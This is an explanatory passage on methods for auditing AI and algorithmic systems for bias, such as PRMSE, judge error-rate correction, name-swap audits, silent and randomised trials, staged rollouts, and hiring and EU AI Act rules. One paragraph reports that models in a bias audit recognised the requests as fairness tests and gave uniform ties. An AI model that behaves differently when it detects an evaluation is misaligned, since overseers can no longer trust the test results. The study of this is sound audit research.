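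In a simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the uncorrected figure for one system ranged from .43 to .71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between .76 and .82, close to the correct value of .80. They recommend having two people score a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, or about 500 if the raters' scores correlate above .65. With only 100 answers, some estimates came out near 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) applies PRMSE to generative AI that marks school work, and suggests comparing the AI's PRMSE with that of a second human rater.

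PRMSE can still hide a program that is too harsh or too generous. Casabianca and colleagues split it into three parts:

PRMSE = r² − d² − (r − s)²

Here r is the correlation between the program's scores and true scores, d is the difference between their averages, and s is the spread of the program's scores. Both d and s are measured in standard deviations of the true scores. Because d is squared, a moderate difference between the averages has little effect.

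In a demonstration of this, the computer's scores on a question with a PRMSE of .986 were made more and more generous. A shift of 0.175 standard deviations, slightly over the limit many testing programmes allow, lowered PRMSE only to .955. A shift of 0.57 lowered it to .661. In a shortened version of the test, that larger shift on one question cut the share of students in the lowest of four levels from 37% to 30%. In the full test, where the question counted for less, the share hardly changed. A testing programme should therefore report the shift, d, separately from PRMSE. It also has to set its own minimum PRMSE, since there is no accepted one.

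The method assumes that raters' errors are random and average to zero. If every rater marks down essays written in a regional dialect, the "true" score includes that penalty, and a program that predicts that score perfectly will have a PRMSE of 1.

### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

When a judge gives only pass or fail verdicts, people can check a sample of answers to find out how often it errs in each direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two error rates to correct the overall pass rate. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate p is then:

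p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Rearranging gives the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers, and checks show that it passes 95% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. The true share of good answers is then (.80 + .70 − 1) / (.95 + .70 − 1) = .50/.65, or about 77%.

The judge's bias depends on how accurate the model it marks is. This judge would pass 30% of the answers from a model that is always wrong and 95% from a model that is always right. It overstates accuracy when the true figure is below about 86% and understates it above that. It also makes models look more alike, because true accuracies of 40% and 60% would appear as 56% and 69%.

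The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because the judge's error rates are estimates. If the judge marks 1,000 answers and people have checked 100 good and 100 bad ones, the corrected 77% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The raw 80% looks more precise, with a margin of only 2.5 points, but its range narrowly misses the right answer.

A developer who can get 200 human checks could instead have people mark 200 random answers and ignore the judge. In this example that gives a margin of about 6 points, slightly smaller than with the correction. The best case for the correction is when half of the answers are good. Even then, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than 85% of the time to beat human marking alone. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote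 for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction is more useful when a developer can reuse one set of checked answers for many later batches.

Reusing the judge's old error rates is safe only if they haven't changed. Suppose a new model writes longer answers, and the judge now rejects only 50% of the bad ones. If 77% of the answers are good, the judge will pass about 85%, and correcting that figure with the old error rates will give 84% instead of 77%. Measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers would help, but the developer would first have to suspect that length affects the judge.

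The correction also changes only the total, so a school could learn from it that its program fails too many essays, but not which students should have passed.

### Changing one irrelevant detail

A paired audit gives the system two copies of a case that differ only in one detail, which shouldn't affect the decision. The auditor doesn't need to know the right decision, because a fair system should treat both copies the same way. Gao and colleagues wrote 24,024 pairs of job applications for about 6,000 real vacancies, changing only the applicant's name within each pair. Each model they tested gave a yes or no answer on whether to offer a phone interview.

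Only pairs in which the two names received different answers carry information about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. The answers differed in 5.8% of pairs, and at that rate an auditor would need to test about 1,100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points.

The average gap between groups can understate how much names matter for individual applicants. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by only 3 points overall, but changing the name changed its decision in 15% of pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average.

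An auditor who tests for bias by swapping the name on an application also needs to know how often the decision changes when the same application is sent twice. If swapping the name changes 10% of decisions and resending the application changes 9%, the name explains very little. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend reporting this second rate, the noise floor, and using several names per group so that the effect of one unusual name isn't mistaken for a racial difference.

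One study gave cases of patients in pain to 24 set-ups of 17 models, varying only the patient's race and sex. After the researchers allowed for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference. However, a smaller study of four models by the same researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. The choice of set-up mattered far more than the patient's identity. The comparison patient, a white man, received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one set-up and 93% from another. A hospital should therefore test the exact model and settings it intends to use.

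An audit's conclusion can depend on how the auditor signals a person's race or gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared signals such as dialect and explicit statements of race. An audit that used only one signal disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

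If a test changes several details at once, the cause of any bias is unclear. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five mostly older models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. In a follow-up with identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

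Newer models may also recognise the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They found no reliable demographic gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons. When the models ranked identical applications under different names, they declared a tie every time. Asked what the request was for, they usually called it a fairness or bias test. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. When Vohra and Ravikiran mixed stronger and weaker applications instead, the models seldom described the request as a test.

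They also planted artificial gaps in some rankings to check what their analysis could detect. It recovered a gap of half a rank position almost exactly, but couldn't distinguish a gap of a tenth of a position from zero. One extra check at first seemed to show a large bias against Black names. The apparent bias disappeared when they compared names on the same applications, because the Black and white names had been on applications of different quality.

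Paired audits can miss a bias that comes from facts the audit doesn't change. For example, changing a patient's race would not have altered the health-risk score, and a formula that undercharges every restaurant by $2,000 will pass any test that changes only the owner's name.

### Searching for groups with one-sided errors

Some faults affect a group that nobody thought to test. If a fault occurs in 0.5% of cases, a random sample of 200 has about a 37% chance of missing it (0.995²⁰⁰). A tester needs about 600 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. But a single error among 600 won't look like a pattern, and finding ten examples takes about 2,000 cases on average.

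Targeted sampling takes less work when the organisation has some idea where to look. If the insurer's algorithm underestimates every claim for one rare injury, a sample of ten claims for each type of injury would include ten underestimates for that injury. The direction of the errors matters because estimates that are all too low may be as accurate as estimates split evenly between too high and too low, but only the first set has a conditional bias.

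Searching through many groups creates false alarms. Among 100 groups with no real fault, about five will look significant at the usual 5% level. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, deal with this as follows:

1. List the properties to test, such as whether a question is long, before looking at any errors.
2. In one part of the data, compare the error rates of cases with and without each property.
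3. Shuffle the property labels at random many times, and keep only differences larger than those that shuffling usually produces.
4. Check the survivors in the rest of the data, requiring a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

They tried this on 160 questions in which a language model had to find a code by looking through linked tables. The procedure confirmed that the model failed far more often on questions that needed a long chain of lookups (65%) than on the others (7.5%). It confirmed no such faults on two public benchmarks, but these had only 115 and 150 cases, so the result is weak evidence that the model had none. In simulations of audits this small, the procedure found a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be roughly 36 to 47 points for the procedure to find it 80% of the time.

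Other methods search more widely or give different guarantees. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) scans very many combined groups, such as older women with a prior conviction, and can check for overestimates and underestimates separately. It then compares the worst group it finds with the worst groups that arise by chance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) can also give an upper bound on how badly a system performs across many groups at once, which is more informative than failing to find a fault. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for clinical risk models, flags groups that are too small to test, so nobody mistakes a lack of data for a clean result.

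An auditor can also use a program to form the groups it compares. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) examined a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Across recorded categories such as age, sex and race, the model's accuracy ranged from .80 to .94. They then had a program sort the test images into 15 groups by visual features and the model's predictions. Across these groups, accuracy ranged from .61 to .92.

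In the worst group, the model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other images. This is partly because the program used the model's own predictions to form the groups, so it could gather images that the model had classified as positive, and in such a group nearly every error is a false alarm. But the program also found two groups with similar recorded features in which the model detected 39% and 15% of enlarged hearts. The records couldn't explain this difference, so a doctor would have to examine the images to find the cause.

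All these searches need a correct answer for each case. If the same bias affects those answers, the system will seem accurate for the group it treats badly.

### Using more than one outcome

A system with the wrong target can pass every test that uses that target. To catch this, an organisation should write down what the decision is meant to achieve, collect at least two measures of it that have different flaws, and compare the system's errors on each measure for each group.

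Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cafés and 1,000 timber yards. In a year the cafés file 300 claims averaging $5,000, and the yards file 30 claims averaging $200,000. A formula could predict the number of claims perfectly, and so be unbiased on that measure. But if the insurer sets premiums in proportion to those predictions, the cafés will pay ten times as much as the timber yards, although the yards cost four times as much to insure ($6 million against $1.5 million). Checking the predictions against the total cost of claims would expose the mistake.

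A test of one kind of output can miss a bias in another. Keita and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, when prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher on average for male versions of a résumé. But the tested models' lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management jobs for men. An employer who tested only the job lists might have approved a model that gives men higher salary estimates.

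When two outcomes disagree, the data can't show which one the organisation should care about. The outcomes may also share a flaw. Medical costs and recorded diagnoses both miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so a health score could look fair on both measures and still understate how ill those people are.

### When trusted labels are scarce

Expert panels are expensive, so an organisation may have thousands of cases but reliable expert verdicts on only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference can combine the two by taking an automated judge's result for all the cases and adjusting it by the average difference between the experts and the judge on the cases the experts checked. If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and experts pass 3 percentage points fewer than the judge in a random sample, the estimated expert pass rate for all 10,000 is 77%.

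The sample has to resemble the full set. Suppose developers checked the judge from the earlier example on equal numbers of good and bad answers. The judge would pass 62.5% of them and people would pass 50%, a difference of 12.5 points. Subtracting that difference from the judge's 80% pass rate on the full set gives 67.5%, although the true rate is 77%. The error-rate formula would still give 77%, because it does not depend on the mix of good and bad answers in the sample.

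Scarce labels also make it hard for an organisation to check its past decisions for bias before training a system on them. It can't tell whether they were biased from each group's success rate, or from the majority view of past decision-makers, who may share a bias.

Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, instead train a model on a recruiter's past decisions, so that it learns the recruiter's bias, and adjust it so that training doesn't add a bias of its own. They then compare the model with a small set of trusted decisions to estimate how the recruiter's error rates differ between groups. The trusted decisions can be about applicants the recruiter never saw. They might come from a panel of senior recruiters with unlimited time, since time pressure makes bias worse. In tests on various kinds of data and bias, this method did as well as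 the alternatives or better.

Small samples limit what these tests can detect. Suppose a panel has judged 50 applicants from each of two groups, and a system is wrong about 10% of one group and 20% of the other. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The panel may also share the recruiters' bias. A model trained on written records can't reproduce a bias that depends on something the records omit, such as an applicant's accent.

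### Matching the test to the bias

A system that passes one of these tests can still fail another. Where reliable outcome data exist, the best first test is to compare both people's judgments and the system's with those outcomes, because this measures the bias of both on the same scale. A paired audit is easy to add because it needs no outcome data.

| Test | Bias it can find | Bias it can miss |
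|---|---|---|
| Score people and the system against outcomes | Answers that are too high or too low, overall or for a known kind of case | Bias in the outcomes themselves |
| Estimate agreement with true scores | Poor tracking of the raters' average; harshness or generosity, if reported separately | Bias that all the raters share |
| Correct for known error rates | A pass rate that is too high or too low | Errors that change with the type of answer; who received the wrong verdict |
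| Change one irrelevant detail | Different treatment because of a name, sex or other stated detail | Bias that works through other facts or affects everyone equally |
| Search for groups with one-sided errors | Conditional bias in groups that nobody had suspected | Small groups and modest differences |
| Use several outcomes | A wrong or incomplete target | A flaw that all the outcomes share |
| Combine many cases with a few trusted labels | Bias in a judge's average, or in past decisions meant for training | Bias in the trusted labels; small differences between groups |

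## Which live trials should come before full deployment?

An organisation should first run a new system on real cases without acting on its answers, then assign cases at random to the system or the usual procedure, starting with a small share at several sites. Tests on past cases can't show whether the system can handle the data it will receive in use, or whether people fare better once staff act on its answers. After the launch, the organisation should keep checking some decisions at random, because when a system makes every decision, those decisions determine much of the evidence about its mistakes.

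### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system processes each new case as it arrives, but the people handling the case never see its answer. The trial shows whether the system is as accurate on current cases as it was on old records.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in Toronto of a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images held back from the original records, the model detected 92% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 69% of the others. The researchers then ran it on 523 new kidneys between August and December 2020, and it labelled all of them as obstructed, including 387 that were not.

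The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected made almost no difference. The model failed mainly because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. The held-back images were also JPEGs, so testing on them couldn't reveal the fault. After the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the model ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one about 85% of the time, up from 50%, the same as guessing. They then retrained it and ran a second silent trial on 711 other kidneys, where the figure was 91% to 92%. The second trial is the fairer test, because the researchers had used the first to find the fault.

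A silent trial still needs a reliable standard for judging the algorithm's results. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial system on 63,083 chest X-rays at five British hospital sites. It classed 12,422 as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays, but a hospital that put "normal" X-rays at the back of the queue would care about the rate among those, about 1 in 400. The experts reviewed only the X-rays on which the system and the radiologist's report disagreed. Nobody rechecked the roughly 11,700 that both considered normal, so the trial couldn't detect an abnormality that both had overlooked.

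The main drawbacks are staff time and delay. In Toronto, a separate research team recorded the predictions for five months to keep them from the doctors. Hiding predictions is ethically difficult because the system may be right when the staff are wrong. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because a hidden warning might have led to treatment. A hospital could let an independent doctor see the warnings and step in during emergencies, though each intervention would change an outcome that the trial was meant to record.

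### Random assignment

To find out what happens when people act on the system's answers, which a silent trial can't show, an organisation can assign cases at random to the system or its usual procedure and compare the results. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial with 93,326 X-rays. An AI system moved suspicious X-rays up the queue, which cut the median wait for a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. Patients with lung cancer still waited about as long for a diagnosis (44 days with the AI and 46 without), because most of the delay came later, in scans and appointments.

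An insurer could assign either single claims or whole offices to the algorithm. Assigning claims gives more precise results, but adjusters who see the algorithm's estimates for some claims may start to imitate them on others. Assigning offices avoids this but requires many offices, since any two may differ for other reasons. Either kind of trial is hard to justify unless it is uncertain whether the algorithm or the adjusters' own judgment is better.

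One of the largest trials of this kind is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), in Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe its design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the images to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read them, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system rated the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram rated 10, and one radiologist read each of the others (about 92%). The radiologists could see the rating, and on higher-risk images the AI marked suspicious areas.

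The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. Women learned about the trial from their screening invitations and could opt out, and 127 of the first 80,160 did. The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening and the next one. They are a useful outcome because finding them doesn't depend on the system's own readings. If the AI and the radiologists overlook the same kind of tumour, the count of cancers found at screening will omit it. But the tumour may grow until the woman feels a lump, and her doctor will then investigate it regardless of the AI's rating.

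*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top rating to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figure hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. A developer who checked only cancers found at screening would have seen a clear improvement, without learning that the new version was no better at flagging interval cancers.

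Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
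| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI-supported method passed. In an earlier analysis, the method had also cut readings by 44%. ecancer reports that AI support reduced later cancer diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

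The 20% limit is also less strict than it sounds. In earlier studies, about 20% to 30% of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. If the true figure is 25%, and better reading could not have caught the rest, an 18% rise in interval cancers would mean that readers missed 72% more of the visible tumours. The AI group probably had no such rise, but the trial can't rule out one nearly that large.

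The higher share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group. Some were probably cancers that would otherwise have been found years later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others may have been harmless growths that would never have caused symptoms. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial's outcomes did not include this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

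AI support raised the share of cancers found at screening by similar amounts across ages and breast densities. But the researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity, so they can't tell whether the AI has a conditional bias against any racial or ethnic group.

### Expanding in stages

A staged launch limits how many people a faulty system can affect. The insurer could give its algorithm a random 1% of claims, then 10%, then half, and move to the next stage only if the results meet a standard it wrote down beforehand.

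Suppose the rule is to stop if the first 400 settled claims cost, on average, over $4,000 more than the algorithm estimated. If costs vary by chance with a standard deviation of $20,000, the average has a standard error of $1,000. The rule would then stop an algorithm whose estimates average $6,000 too low about 98% of the time, and one whose estimates average only $2,000 too low, as the adjusters' do, about 2% of the time.

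Fixing the number of claims matters as much as fixing the limit. Suppose the insurer stops whenever the algorithm looks worse than the adjusters by more than 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. It would stop an equally good algorithm 2.5% of the time if it checked once, but about 10% of the time if it checked ten times as claims came in. Without a rule, managers who have already paid for the system can keep asking for a few more months of data.

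MASAI had a rule of this kind. The control method was finding about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could halt the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3. When they checked after 80,000 women had joined, AI-supported reading was finding 6.1 per 1,000. If the rate had been 3, the AI group of 40,000 women would already have had about 80 undetected cancers. To get an earlier warning, the researchers also monitored whether radiologists were calling back fewer women than before the trial.

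Staging slows the launch, because the organisation has to wait for outcomes at each stage. Interval cancers take two years to count, so a programme that expanded every month would do so long before it had results from the previous stage. Staging also raises an ethical problem, since people in the early stages bear the risk of an unproven system, while later ones wait for its benefits if it works. An organisation with many offices can at least choose their order at random, which also lets it compare offices that have switched with those still waiting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of stroke care that made this kind of comparison.

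### Accepting some rejected cases at random

Once a system makes the decisions, selective labels hide its wrongful rejections. An organisation can uncover them by accepting a small random share of the cases the system would reject and recording how they turn out.

Suppose the insurer's formula refuses 2,000 restaurants a year because it predicts that each will cost $30,000, against a premium of $20,000. The insurer accepts 100 of them at random. If the formula is right, the insurer should expect to lose $1 million. If the restaurants cost $20,000 on average, it should expect to break even and learn that it has been turning away acceptable customers. With a standard deviation of $40,000 in a restaurant's yearly cost, the average over 100 restaurants has a standard error of $4,000, which is small enough to distinguish an average cost of $30,000 from one of $20,000.

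The insurer would learn little about rare cases from that sample. If 5% of the refused restaurants are food trucks, it will accept only about five of them. It could accept a larger share of food trucks and give each one less weight in the overall average. Staff should not know which customers were accepted this way, because they may treat those customers differently.

The nearest medical example is the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, which followed up women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers invited the women whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% and randomly chose which of those who agreed would have an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was over five times less common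 among those who had the scan.

The trial tested radiologists' decisions to clear women whom the AI rated as high risk. It couldn't reveal cancers in women whom the AI rated as low risk, and looking for those would be expensive. In MASAI's interim results, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 women with risk ratings of 1 to 7. Even if ten times as many were present, a hospital would need about 500 scans to find one.

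Random acceptance is ethical only when a wrong acceptance does limited and repairable harm. An insurer can absorb a bad year, but a borrower who can't repay a loan may end up worse off than if the bank had refused it, and a court can't release dangerous defendants to test a risk score. Organisations can exclude such cases from random acceptance, but then they learn nothing about those cases.

### Comparing cases around a cutoff

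Without a lottery, an organisation can still compare cases just above and below a sharp cutoff, like the restaurants that scored 69 and 70 in the earlier example. The comparison changes nobody's treatment, so it is cheap and raises few ethical objections of its own. But the system is already in use, so it may harm many people before the results arrive.

MASAI had such a cutoff, because only women its AI system rated 10 got two readers. If women just below the cutoff had many more interval cancers than women just above it, a second reader would probably have helped the women below it. The comparison would also include any effect of the radiologist seeing a 9 instead of a 10. But the whole AI group had only 82 interval cancers, so very few would fall near the cutoff. The method works much better for common outcomes, such as missed payments.

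*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends random assignment where it is feasible and designs that imitate an experiment where it isn't. A cutoff comparison, which is one of those designs, can show whether the cutoff is in the right place, but random assignment can also test the system's decisions on cases far from the cutoff.

### Blind rescoring

Some judgments, such as essay scores, have no later outcome to check them against. For these, the organisation can have people judge a sample of the cases without seeing the system's answers, because people tend to move towards a score they have seen. The sample has to be random and the new scores able to go up or down, unlike in the rescoring of state tests in Texas.

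If a program and a human rater typically differ by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, rescoring 400 essays would show how much harsher or more lenient the program is than people on average, to within about 0.15 points. The cost can be modest. For *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits for $1,000, or $12.50 a visit. They didn't know whether the diagnoses and orders came from a model or from the clinicians who had seen the patients. That review used recorded visits, but the same method works on live ones.

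Reviewing only the cases where the AI and the human disagree takes more work than one might expect and still misses errors that both make. In LungIMPACT, experts carried out about 28,000 reviews of X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. Patients whose cancer neither had spotted waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had judged the X-ray abnormal. X-rays can't show every lung cancer, so some of those misses were unavoidable. Rechecking a random sample of the X-rays that both had passed would help to show how many could have been avoided.

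An organisation that finds an error in the sample owes the person affected a correction. If the errors form a pattern, it also has to rescore similar cases outside the sample, which can cost far more than the test. Blind rescoring can't reveal a bias that the human raters share with the program.

### Why the number of sites matters

MASAI recruited women at four screening sites, but radiologists at a single centre in Malmö read all the mammograms, using one AI system and one type of machine. Its results from 100,000 women are therefore strong evidence about that centre but much weaker evidence about others.

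Suppose an insurer wants to know its algorithm's average error across all its offices. Costs vary by luck with a standard deviation σ of $20,000. The algorithm's bias also varies between offices with a standard deviation τ of $2,000, perhaps because local hospitals charge different prices. If the insurer tests n claims, spread equally over k randomly chosen offices, then:

variance of the estimated bias = τ²/k + σ²/n

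| Claims tested | Error due to luck | Error due to choice of offices | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from 1 office | $200 | $2,000 | $2,010 |
| 2,000 from 20 offices | $447 | $447 | $632 |
| 10,000 from 20 offices | $200 | $447 | $490 |

The 2,000 claims from 20 offices give an estimate about three times as precise as 10,000 claims from one office. The single office also gives false confidence, because its data show only the $200. The insurer can't tell from one office whether the algorithm makes a $4,000 error everywhere or the error comes from something local, such as the file format in Toronto.

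A larger English trial of AI in breast screening should provide broader evidence than MASAI. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, or about £14 per woman. The same story in The Citizen (2026) gives the number of sites as 30.

### What current rules require

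New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The audit must compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and of different races or ethnicities, and employers must publish the results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the published results in an "audit of the audits".

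If a tool recommends 40% of men and 32% of women, the audit will report a ratio of .8, which is a useful warning. But a tool that recommended the best 40% of men and the worst 40% of women would get a ratio of 1, because the audit doesn't check how well anyone would have done the job. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it could miss a bias against older candidates or a penalty like the one Kyle Behm apparently received for his mental health condition.

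The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in a December 2025 review. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city had flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

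The European Union's AI Act will require more, but its main rules for "high-risk" systems do not yet apply. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Stand-alone systems, which had been due to comply by August 2026, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* places hiring and credit-scoring tools in the first group and medical devices in the second. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules took effect.

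The postponed rules will make developers manage risks, look for bias in their training data and test a system before they sell it. This could expose some conditional biases that the New York audits miss. But the rules don't generally require a silent trial, random assignment or blind rescoring. The developer of a health-risk score could document that the score predicts costs accurately for every group, and a regulator would have to notice that cost was the wrong target.

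An amendment already in force extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could make it easier to compare results between ethnic groups, which the MASAI researchers lacked the data to do.

Live trials of medical AI remain rare in the United States too. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that 34 of the AI devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, or 2.5%, were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had evaluated outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Melissa McCradden, who worked on the Toronto kidney study, wants silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.
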